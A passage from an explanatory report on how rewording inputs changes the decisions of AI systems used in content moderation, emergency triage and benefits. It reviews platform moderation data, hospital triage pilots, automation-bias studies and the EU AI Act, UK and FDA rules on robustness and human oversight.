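The role a prompt assigns to the model can also affect its labels. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), researchers gave four LLMs different personality types before asking them to label hate speech, and Qwen2.5-7B's labels differed substantially between personalities. Platforms don't need to give a moderator a personality type, but many prompts begin by assigning the model a role.

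Specialised safety models come with a built-in policy. Chance and Chang argue that such models, including Llama Guard 3, can't be steered. Its successor, Llama Guard 4, seems at least partly steerable. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced its policy with Bluesky's, its false flags on posts from verified organisations fell from 15.3% to 4.5%. Llama 4, the general model it is based on, flagged 2.0%.

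*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes making moderation decisions without the policy text. The system finds stored posts that are similar enough to the new one and counts their labels as votes. To change the policy, staff relabel the stored posts. Decisions therefore don't depend on how the policy is worded, but rewording a new post can still change the decision because it may then resemble different stored posts.

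### What platforms use and publish

Bluesky combines software with human moderators. According to Majumdar and colleagues, an outside company's software applies labels such as nudity and self-harm, while people handle rudeness, intolerance and threats. On random posts, everything the system flagged was a violation, but it caught only 12% of violations. Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that the company is moving to "AI-first" moderation, a phrase that can cover older classifiers as well as LLMs.

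In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), Meta credits its use of LLMs with reducing nudity and sexual activity on Facebook. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, says that LLMs had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review by June and that human review of some kinds of content could fall by more than 90%. Hutchinson's (2026) headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, makes a much broader claim.

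Meta says it switches to AI only after the new system has consistently beaten its existing methods in tests. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), it also says people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and on reports to the police, but it doesn't explain how it orders the cases left for human review.

Meta's main published error figure is the precision of its removals, which averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one removal in twelve was a mistake. In the third quarter of 2025, the figures were above 90% and 87%, according to Social Media Today, which also quotes Meta as saying that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. With hundreds of billions of items posted that quarter, that could be more than 100 million mistakes. Precision doesn't count violations that Meta missed, and these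 figures combine decisions made by LLMs, older software and people.

Meta told the Guardian that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Staff told the newspaper that the AI often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected, as Dupré (2026) recounts in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Both accounts could be accurate, because an average dominated by common languages and obvious violations can improve while decisions about slang or smaller languages get worse. Meta could test this by publishing precision for each language and dialect.

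The share of appeals that succeed would be another useful check, but Meta doesn't include it among the headline findings of its 2026 report. Even a complete count of successful appeals would leave out users who didn't appeal and reports of threats that sat too long in the queue. Large platforms also have to publish reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announces research towards guidance for the industry.

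## Do hospital pilots and human reviewers catch the problem?

Hospitals that use AI for triage have mostly measured how quickly patients move through and how much work the AI saves staff. Those measurements don't test whether a patient would have received different advice if someone had described the case differently. Hospitals often rely on staff to catch such mistakes, which works only if staff see the case and are willing to overrule the AI.

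### A triage adviser in three emergency departments

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Andrew Taylor and colleagues, 2025) examines a system that recommends a triage level to nurses. Three emergency departments in one American health system introduced it at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared the 180 days before each launch with the 180 days after it, across 174,648 visits.

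The system that Levin, Steinhart and colleagues describe in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* receives the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, chief complaint and active medical problems. It uses these to estimate the patient's chances of needing critical care or dying in hospital, of needing emergency surgery, and of needing admission. If the chance of critical care or surgery is high enough, the system recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the chance of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with reasons in plain language, and may choose another level.

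The next table shows the levels that nurses assigned. The figures for levels 1 and 2 are the visits left after subtracting the other levels.

| Level | 180 days before | 180 days after |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4–5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |

Patients in levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast track that doesn't need a bed, so this shift can shorten waits. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and after adjusting for other changes, the researchers attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the system. The departments also handled 7,840 more visits, but even if all of these were minor, they would explain less than two-thirds of the increase in levels 4 and 5. Nurses were therefore probably rating similar patients as less urgent than before.

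These counts don't measure accuracy. Moving a patient from level 3 to level 4 is an improvement only if the patient can safely wait, and judging that requires knowing what happened to the patient later. The before-and-after comparison is also weakened because each department's two periods fell in different halves of the year, during a pandemic, although the staggered launches and the adjustment reduce that problem.

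Hospitals have a financial reason to adopt such a system even if no one has tested its consistency. Levin and colleagues estimate that the three departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most hospital costs are fixed, but by only $0.9 million if the cost per visit is constant. Levin and several co-authors work for Danaher, which makes the system.

Most of the rewording in the LLM tests couldn't affect this system directly, because it doesn't read the nurse's notes or the patient's message. Framing can still enter through the chief complaint. If a patient is breathless and frightened, one nurse may enter "shortness of breath" and another "anxiety", so the model receives different inputs for the same patient. The list of active problems can also include an old psychiatric diagnosis. Taylor's study didn't test either effect, because it compared periods of time rather than versions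 of the same case. A hospital could test the effect of the chief complaint by finding past visits where two complaints were equally reasonable, swapping one for the other, and counting how often the triage level changed.

In other live systems, wording can affect the recommendation more directly. Nine emergency departments in Shanghai use one that applies language processing to the chief complaint and combines the result with vital signs to recommend one of four triage levels. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* surveyed nurses there about their willingness to use the system. Their answers can't show whether rewording a complaint changes the recommendation.

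### Calls to Duke and forms in the NHS App

Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is adding an AI voice agent to the telephone line that patients use to reach triage nurses. The agent, Sage, made by Ellipsis Health, collects details from callers and filters out requests that aren't clinical. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reported on 3 December that the agent would go to all eight of the institute's locations after a pilot. *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the share of calls going directly to triage nurses had fallen from 75% to 26%, and gives a projected saving of 7,200 hours of staff time a year.

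For every 1,000 calls, 490 fewer now go straight to a nurse, though some of those callers may still speak to one after the agent has taken their details. The agent could mistake a clinical call for an administrative one. A patient on chemotherapy might say, "I'm a bit shivery, so could I move tomorrow's appointment?" That is a scheduling request, but Yesil notes that even a low fever in such a patient can signal a life-threatening infection. If the agent misrouted 1% of the 490 calls, about five patients per 1,000 calls would be at risk of a delay.

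Yesil warns that fewer calls to nurses don't show that decisions are safer, and mentions no test of whether rewording a call changes the advice. Such a test would need the same symptom to appear in several calls, sometimes as the reason for calling and sometimes as an aside.

England's National Health Service (NHS) is planning a much larger rollout. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care* describes a triage tool in the NHS App that chooses its questions based on the patient's earlier answers. The tool then either directs the patient to a service, such as a GP, pharmacy or emergency department, or gives clinicians information to help them prioritise the case. NHS England expects it to reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months of the July 2026 announcement and all app users by April 2028.

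The evidence offered for expanding the NHS App's AI triage tool is a trial at one Sussex practice with 23,000 patients, where 29% fewer people queued on the phone and satisfaction held steady. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* notes that NHS England hasn't published how many patients used the tool, whether they simply moved from the phone to online requests, or whether the practice's total workload fell. Stan's *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (2026) reports that health leaders have also questioned the evidence. A separate product, Rapid Health's Smart Triage, was already available through the app to over one million patients in April, according to Health Tech World's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* (2026).

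Adaptive questions could make the NHS tool more or less sensitive to framing. A question about breathlessness can recover a symptom the patient left out. But if the patient begins with "tired all the time" and the tool then asks about sleep and mood, it may never ask about breathlessness. NHS England doesn't mention testing for this in its announcement. A useful test would assign volunteers the same symptoms to report, have them answer in their own words, and compare where the tool sends them.

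The doctor who speaks for the Sussex practice says the tool hasn't replaced clinicians' judgment. This claim is more plausible for the cases it passes to clinicians than for those it sends directly to self-care or a pharmacy. Patients can still contact the practice in the usual ways, but that only protects those who doubt the tool's advice.

### What the pooled studies measure

In an October article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. They could combine only four, all from adult emergency departments, to estimate how well AI predicts critical illness or deterioration. The pooled AUC, the ranking measure that Pokharel and colleagues used for housing, was 0.874, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The studies varied so much that a new one would be expected to score anywhere from 0.80 to 0.92. In four studies that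 directly compared AI with another method, the AI's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher.

A hospital can't calculate from these figures alone how many fewer critically ill patients it would miss, because that also depends on the level of risk at which it chooses to have staff act. Ashour and El-Banna calculate that, under certain assumptions, AI could prevent 12 to 38 missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits and cause 45 to 120 more unnecessary escalations. Nobody observed those changes in a hospital. The review concludes that the evidence doesn't establish that AI improves patient outcomes or is ready for routine use.

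The review doesn't include sensitivity to wording among its outcomes, and a high AUC doesn't rule it out. If an anxious tone raised every patient's estimated risk by the same amount, the order of the patients and the AUC would stay the same, but more patients would cross the threshold for urgent care. The review also covers only studies published by the end of 2025, so it leaves out the 2026 tests of rewording.

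### Do clinicians reject wrong advice?

In Taylor's departments, a nurse assesses every patient and has the final say. The strength of this safeguard depends on how reliably nurses notice bad recommendations. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong, suggest that clinicians often don't notice.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure. Unaided, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. One of the biases was to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Showing clinicians which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the biased model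 recovered only about two points, which could have been chance. Taylor's system gives explanations in words rather than highlighted images. These may work better, but a hospital shouldn't assume so.

Experience helps human reviewers catch wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

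*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which doctors in Pakistan received advice from an LLM. They scored 85% for diagnostic accuracy when the advice contained no planted errors and 73% when some of it did. All the doctors had been trained to use AI and were free to ignore the advice.

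None of these experiments involved triage nurses, who can see and question their patients, and the researchers planted the errors. Real errors may be easier or harder to spot. Errors caused by framing are likely to be among the harder ones because they often move a patient between neighbouring levels that both look reasonable. The nurse also reads only one version of the case, so can't see that another wording would have produced different advice. If the record calls the patient "difficult", that word may influence both the model and the person checking its advice.

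Having nurses record their own triage level before they see the AI's would make the check more independent. The hospital would then know how often nurses change their minds and whether the changes help. The extra step takes time, and in a busy department nurses may start choosing levels they expect to match the AI's.

In a Mount Sinai study, nurses and a model predicted which patients would need admission, rather than which were most urgent. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* reports that the study covered nearly 50,000 visits at seven hospitals and involved more than 500 nurses. Combining the nurses' predictions with the model's was not significantly more accurate than using the model alone. That weakens the idea that adding a person always improves the result. But because patients in serious danger are rare, average accuracy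 can stay almost the same even if nurses correct the model's mistakes about a few of them.

### The cases nobody reviews

Review works quite differently when software decides what a person sees. Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are urgent. The software flags 80 of the urgent messages and 400 others, and a nurse reads everything it flags. If the nurse never makes a mistake, all 400 false alarms disappear, but the 20 urgent messages without a flag remain in the ordinary queue. In general,

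share of urgent cases caught = share flagged × share of those that the reviewer recognises

The second share can't exceed 1, so the reviewer can't raise the total above the share that the software flags. A better reviewer, or a second one, wouldn't help the other 20 patients. If those patients wrote more calmly than the rest, the clinic has a framing problem that its reviewers will never see.

Reading a random sample of unflagged messages would help find missed cases, but these are rare. In this example, 20 of 9,520 unflagged messages are urgent. A nurse who read 500 unflagged messages would have about a one-in-three chance of finding no urgent ones, and would have to read about 1,300 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. To test the effect of framing with less reading, staff could take the 80 urgent messages that the software did flag, rewrite each in a calmer tone without changing the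 facts, run it again, and count how many lose their flag. They would still need random samples to find mistakes unrelated to tone.

The clinic could also lower the threshold so that the software flags more messages. That makes sense as long as nurses have time to read them. If the software flags more than they can keep up with, urgent messages will wait in the flagged queue too.

### Are triage nurses steadier?

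Human triage also depends on who does it. The Emergency Severity Index leaves much to the nurse's intuition, as ACEP Now's *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023) points out. Mirhaghi and colleagues (2015), in *Reliability of the Emergency Severity Index*, pooled 19 studies and found an agreement coefficient of 0.79, which is usually considered good (1 is perfect agreement).

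An agreement score of 0.79 still leaves room for a lot of disagreement, because many of the studies used weighted kappa, which penalises small differences lightly. Suppose nurses put a quarter of patients in level 2, half in level 3 and a quarter in level 4, and never differ by more than one level. With the common version of the measure, which squares the distance between levels, a score of 0.79 means that two nurses disagree about 21% of patients. Some of those disagreements are between levels 2 and 3, which can affect how soon a doctor sees the patient.

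Nurses can also agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Emergency Department Triage Using the Emergency Severity Index*, Mistry and colleagues (2018) gave standard written cases to 87 nurses in Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The nurses chose the official triage level about 59% of the time.

Four of the five models that Young and Matthews tested changed their level in 10% to 13% of pairs when the patient's name and gender changed. Those rates are lower than the nurses' 21%, but they compare one model's answers to two versions of a case, whereas the nurses' figure compares two people reading the same version. For a direct comparison, a tester would give both versions to the same nurses, with enough time between readings for them to forget the case. The MIT researchers didn't do this with their physicians.

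Written cases also leave out how staff resolve their differences. *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice*, a study based on observation and interviews in three Danish emergency departments, describes triage as an ongoing negotiation among staff, not a single act of classification. A colleague may notice that a patient looks worse than the triage level suggests, which lets staff correct each other in a way that agreement scores don't measure. But a confident colleague could also talk a nurse out of a correct decision. An AI recommendation becomes part of this negotiation, and staff may give it too much weight because it seems impartial.

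Staff aren't obviously more consistent than models. Some models repeat their own answers far more often than two nurses agree with each other, as Gemini-3-Flash did when it read identical cases twice. Whether this consistency is an advantage depends partly on how many places use the same model.

### One error in many places

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that a single arbitrary decision by a single organisation, meaning roughly one that no good reason supports, usually isn't a serious moral wrong in itself. People meet many decision-makers, so someone whom one employer rejects for a silly reason can apply to another. The wrong becomes serious when many organisations use the same algorithm, because the same people are then rejected everywhere for the same bad reason.

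Suppose ten housing services each wrongly turn away 10% of eligible applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the services make independent mistakes, about 65% of applicants get at least one wrong refusal, but practically nobody gets ten. If the services all use a model that reacts in the same way to the same file, the total number of mistakes is the same, but they all affect the same 10% of applicants. Every service refuses those people, leaving them no chance of a home, perhaps because of one remark that a caseworker once typed.

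The argument fits housing and online platforms better than a single medical emergency, because someone having an asthma attack goes to one hospital rather than applying to many. In medicine, the repetition mostly happens over time. A "frequent visitor" label stays in a patient's record from one visit to the next, and some people write apologetically in every message. The next nurse might react differently to the same wording, but a different reaction is less likely if every hospital uses the same model.

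Repeat noise slightly weakens the argument, since some people will get a different answer if they ask again. Creel and Hellman suggest adding randomness so that the same people don't always lose. That could work for housing applicants with almost equal needs, but it would be indefensible for a patient with crushing chest pain, where the right response is to fix the error.

The main reply is that a shared error is easier to find and fix. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues that investigators can examine an algorithm in ways they can't examine a human mind. A tester can give a model a thousand pairs of cases overnight, whereas nurses would get tired and probably notice the pattern. If the supplier corrects the model, every hospital that uses it can benefit.

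Correcting a biased program has worked at least once in health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found that a widely used program underestimated how ill Black patients were because it predicted medical costs instead of illness (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health needs of populations*, 2019). When the researchers and the program's maker changed what it predicted, their measure of the bias fell by 84%. Correcting thousands of separate human judgments would have been much harder.

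But the researchers had access to the program's scores and to patients' records, and the maker was willing to cooperate. The reply by Kleinberg and colleagues depends on someone having that access and using it. For the hospital systems above, the published results cover patient flow, phone queues and staff time, so easier auditing is still mostly a potential advantage. A supplier can also introduce a new error in every hospital it serves with one update. Using different models in different hospitals would keep the same patient from being disadvantaged every time, but someone would have to test each model separately.

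### Learning which words work

If wording affects priority, people have a reason to learn which words raise it. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) treat this as a game in which an organisation chooses a rule for sorting people. People who know the rule can change how they appear to it, and they do so when the benefit outweighs the effort or expense. Changing a blood test result is difficult, but adding "I can't cope" to a message takes almost no effort once someone knows that it raises priority.

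Suppose 20 of 100 patients have urgent problems, and a model correctly puts those 20 at the front of the queue in random order. Their average position is 10.5. If 30 other patients learn a phrase that gets them into the urgent group, the average position of the original 20 falls to 25.5. An urgent patient whose old wording no longer gets them into that group would be even further back. If the model reacts to tone, this can happen without anyone lying about a symptom.

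Some strategic wording is useful. A patient who learns to mention when a pain started and what makes it worse gives a better account, and services should encourage that. Strategic wording does harm when it gains people priority without adding new relevant information. The advantage also goes to those who know the system, write fluently or have help. An applicant with an experienced caseworker or a chatbot to redraft a letter may describe the same need more effectively than someone writing alone in a second language.

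An organisation might respond by demanding stronger language before it treats a case as urgent. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) shows that this can backfire because people who already deserved to qualify must then make an extra effort to prove it. In triage, a quiet patient with a serious illness would have to sound more alarmed. It is safer to ask everyone the same direct questions and give more weight to facts that staff can check, such as vital signs. For problems with few measurable signs, such as pain or fear of a violent partner, the organisation still has to rely on what people tell it.

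Staff can also learn how the system responds to different wording. In a department like those Taylor studied, a nurse worried about a patient might discover that one chief complaint produces level 2 and another level 3, and enter the first to get the patient a bed. The nurse could override the AI instead, but changing the complaint may be quicker if only an override requires an explanation. The hospital's records would then show that the nurse agreed with the AI.

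## What do laws and regulators require about consistency?

Suppose two men, Tom and Martin, message a hospital about the same chest pain. They are the same age, have the same ethnicity and first language, and give the same facts, but Martin also apologises for wasting anyone's time. The hospital's AI model rates Martin as less urgent than Tom because of the apology, and a nurse accepts both ratings, so Martin waits longer.

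Three kinds of legal rule might help Martin. Equal treatment rules forbid organisations from disadvantaging people because of protected traits such as race, sex or disability. Rules on reasoned decisions require organisations to explain their decisions and often to hear complaints. Robustness rules require a product to keep working properly when its inputs vary. Only the robustness rules clearly cover what happened to Martin, and the main European provision on robustness doesn't apply yet.

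### Equal treatment without a protected trait

In 2024 the US health department issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act that forbids hospitals receiving federal money to discriminate through "patient care decision support tools", which include paper flowcharts as well as AI. These hospitals must also make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. They had until May 2025 to comply. Apologetic wording does not measure any of these traits, so the rule gives hospitals no reason to test whether it changes a tool's advice.

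The rule covers some of the labels that lowered patients' priority in Jarrett's tests. A serious psychiatric condition can count as a disability, so a hospital whose model gives lower priority to patients with a psychiatric history may be discriminating. "Frequent visitor" is not a protected trait, though many frequent visitors have a chronic illness that would qualify as a disability.

Tone can also be a proxy for a protected trait. If women apologise more often than men, a model that penalises apologies puts women at a disadvantage. British law calls this indirect discrimination, and since 2024 the Equality Act has allowed people outside the affected group to sue if the same practice disadvantages them in the same way. Martin could therefore in principle rely on the harm to women. He would need evidence that women apologise more and that the model penalises apologies, and he could hardly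 get the latter without access to the model. This route is narrower in the United States because an executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to deprioritise enforcement against unintentional group disparities.

British public bodies also have a duty to consider how their decisions affect people with protected traits. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential. By the same reasoning, an NHS hospital can't just accept a vendor's assurance that a triage model is fair. But the duty would lead the hospital to test how apologies affect the model's advice only if it had reason to link apologies to a protected trait.

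The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the broader principle that like cases should be treated alike, whatever trait is involved. But the Charter binds national authorities only when they apply EU law, and hospital triage mostly falls outside that law. In *Gallaher* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that inconsistency is not a separate ground for challenging a public body in English law. Inconsistency can still help to show that a decision was irrational. A court might well find it irrational to rank patients by politeness, if Martin could prove that the hospital had done so.

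### Reasons and complaints

If Martin asked why he had to wait, the nurse could truthfully answer that his vital signs were normal and his pain was moderate. Tom had the same vital signs and pain, and the nurse could have given a just as sensible reason for seeing him sooner. These explanations would not show that the apology had an effect. To find that out, someone would have to compare the two cases or run Martin's message again without the apology.

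This limits what Martin could gain from Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but it can't explain an effect of wording that it has never measured.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to a general duty of consistency, at least for online platforms. They must enforce their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate" manner. When a platform removes a post, it must tell the author which facts and rule it relied on, and whether it used automation. On all but small platforms, the author then has at least six months to complain, and the platform can't decide the complaint by software alone. The complaint is more useful against framing effects than the explanation, because a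 person rereads the post and may not react to the wording as the model did.

A platform that removes a post in one dialect but keeps the same post in another is arguably not enforcing its rules objectively. The Act doesn't prescribe a test for this. The largest platforms must publish accuracy indicators for their automated moderation in each official EU language. Those figures could help identify poor moderation in Maltese, but they don't cover Tamil or measure whether decisions change when someone rewords a post in the same language.

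Platforms must also handle reports of illegal content in a timely and non-arbitrary way. Yet the Act requires them to prioritise reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations that national regulators have approved for their expertise. The source of a report is therefore a legitimate reason to prioritise it, although a framing test might treat the source as incidental.

In Britain, central government departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. The template covers the tool's purpose, data, performance, risks and human oversight, but it doesn't require a flip rate or a count of missed cases. The Department for Work and Pensions could therefore publish its record for the letter scanner without either figure. Journalists and researchers can use these records to ask better questions, but a claimant can't learn from them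 why a letter went unread.

### Which triage systems the EU calls high-risk

The robustness rules in the EU's *AI Act* apply to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for police, fire and medical services, or triage emergency patients. It also lists systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services.

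The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) and its web page *Essential Services* give examples of AI systems that count as high-risk and of systems that do not.

| | High-risk | Outside the category or exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | Spotting life-threatening calls in a queue, even if a person decides which to answer first | Transcribing calls and picking out keywords |
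| Health care | Prioritising patients in an emergency department, or judging the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service | Scheduling appointments |
| Benefits and housing | Ranking applicants for social housing or home care | Translating applications, or summarising medical reports for a caseworker who also reviews them |

Ranking counts as high-risk even when it affects only how soon someone gets help. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that assesses applications for unemployment support and ranks them because staff can't process them all at once. A tool that only looks for signs of distress in letters, without assessing eligibility, is harder to classify.

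The exemptions matter because the exempt tools can change how information is framed. GPT-4's summaries made medical students more likely to recommend self-care, and an AI summary of a medical report might sway a caseworker in the same way. The Commission exempts summaries on condition that the caseworker reviews the relevant information in the reports, which removes the problem only if busy staff do so. Caseworkers who rely on a translation usually can't check the original.

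Keeping a person in charge doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). A vendor therefore can't avoid the rules by describing its product as mere advice. The guidelines are not binding, however, and they state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

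A triage tool may also be a medical device. Device law requires an outside body to assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A triage tool that needs this assessment is high-risk under a separate part of the AI Act, which covers regulated products. The European Commission reserves the Annex III route for other triage tools, such as software that ranks patients without assessing them clinically.

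### No deadline before December 2027

The rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 as first planned, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). The EU changed the dates through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was signed in July 2026 and took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The regulated products include medical devices, according to the National Law Review (2026).

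As of December 2026, no triage system in the EU has to meet the AI Act's requirements on robustness or human oversight. Software that ranks emergency patients without clinically assessing them will have to comply eight months before software that does assess them. Systems already in use when the rules start will mostly be exempt until their makers significantly change the design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

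In the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, lawmakers blame late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the original rules demand too much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time.

The amending law also allows the Commission to limit some AI Act requirements for products whose own safety laws already give equal protection. A triage tool that is a medical device could therefore end up mostly under device law even after August 2028.

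### Would a high flip rate breach Article 15?

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform "consistently in those respects" throughout their lifecycle. On a narrow reading, this requires a system's accuracy to stay steady, but not its answers to individual cases. In the worked example of an invented hospital, the model would meet this requirement because the anxious wording changed some patients' recommendations but not the model's overall accuracy.

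Another part of Article 15 supports a wider reading. It requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people interact with them. Patients often describe the same pain in different ways, which makes the input inconsistent, and a triage system that can't cope with that is hard to call resilient. On this reading, Martin's treatment is a robustness problem regardless of his age, sex or ethnicity.

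Even then, the Act sets no maximum flip rate, and a high rate wouldn't prove a breach, because some flips are repeat noise and others move a patient between two defensible levels. An extreme rate might be enough. For example, a provider would struggle to defend Nemotron-3-Super as robust, because its answers differed in most pairs that should have matched. For most models, a regulator would need evidence that flips were well above repeat noise and led to under-triage in cases where clinicians agreed on the urgency. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this standard in the small test that added a bystander's remark to ketoacidosis cases.

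Under the "as resilient as possible" standard, the answer also depends on the remedies available. A provider that could cheaply remove most of the effect but chose not to would have a weak defence. Leaving some sensitivity to wording could be lawful, however, if every known remedy made the model miss more emergencies.

Articles 9 and 13 would strengthen a case against a provider. Article 9 requires providers to test that the system performs consistently for its purpose, using metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. Under Article 13, the instructions must describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy or robustness, so a provider that found that apologies lowered urgency would have to warn hospitals. If a provider never looked for this effect, it would have nothing to report, but it would have to explain why its tests left out apologies, which patients make every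 day.

The Act's rules on bias in training and test data may also help. As EU lawmakers restate them in the Omnibus, they cover biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Any one of these effects is enough, so a bias against apologetic patients could count because it endangers their health, even if no protected trait is involved.

Technical standards are supposed to turn such general terms into something a company can check. Once the EU has published the reference of a harmonised standard, a provider that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. European Parliament Research reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that by October 2026 only a standard on quality management, which concerns how a company organises its work, was out. The most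 relevant standard here, on accuracy and robustness, is draft prEN 18229-2.

It is unlikely to set a single limit on how often rewording changes a system's output, because it has to cover systems as different as those that grade exams and those that dispatch ambulances. It could instead require providers to choose suitable measures and justify them. Whether providers must test reworded inputs would then matter more than any numerical limit. A hospital that wants a firm limit sooner can write one into its purchase contract, along with the test the supplier must pass.

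Providers that sell dispatch or benefits systems covered by Annex III will assess their own compliance, without review by an outside body. National authorities can later investigate and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### What oversight would add

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Organisations that use the system must give this job to people with the necessary training and authority.

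Martin's nurse could have had all of this and still accepted his rating, because it looked reasonable. Training didn't fully protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial from bad advice either. Article 14 guarantees the nurse the power to overrule the model, but the nurse also needs a reason to use it, such as an on-screen warning that the rating changes when the apology is removed. The Act requires two people to confirm a match from some biometric identification systems, but it has no such rule for triage.

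### Repeatability in medical device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires manufacturers to design software for "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with its intended use. Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 contain nearly the same requirement, taken from an older EU directive.

Repeatability is the nearest legal equivalent of low repeat noise. A manufacturer whose model gives the same message different urgency levels on two runs already has a compliance problem under this rule. But a perfectly repeatable model could still give Martin the lower priority every time because of his apology. That effect falls under reliability and performance, which manufacturers must support with clinical evidence, but neither law mentions tests with reworded cases.

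These rules apply only if the manufacturer intends the software for a medical purpose. In Britain, much stand-alone medical software has fallen into the lowest risk class, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, has long planned to move more of it into classes that need outside assessment.

### Where the FDA draws the line

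In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that software must meet to be exempt.

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works from medical information of the kind clinicians normally use.
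- It offers recommendations to a health professional without directing the decision.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and so needn't rely mainly on the software.

Emergency triage software will usually fail the last condition. The FDA considers that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning, and that automation bias grows under time pressure. One of its examples of a device is an algorithm that uses a radiologist's findings to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre.

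The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against some software that sorts less urgent cases. One example is software that directs patients with chronic low back pain to either conservative care or a surgeon, provided a professional reviews the recommendation. The FDA does intend to regulate similar software for acute back pain after an injury. Software that prioritises referrals to a rheumatologist could plausibly avoid enforcement too, even though LLMs rated such cases as less urgent when the referring doctor made a dismissive remark.

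The guidance recommends that makers of exempt software describe how they validated it and alert users to missing or unexpected inputs. It doesn't mention testing whether rewording changes the advice. A rheumatologist who reviewed the basis for a recommendation might see the dismissive remark among the inputs but couldn't tell how much it had changed the result.

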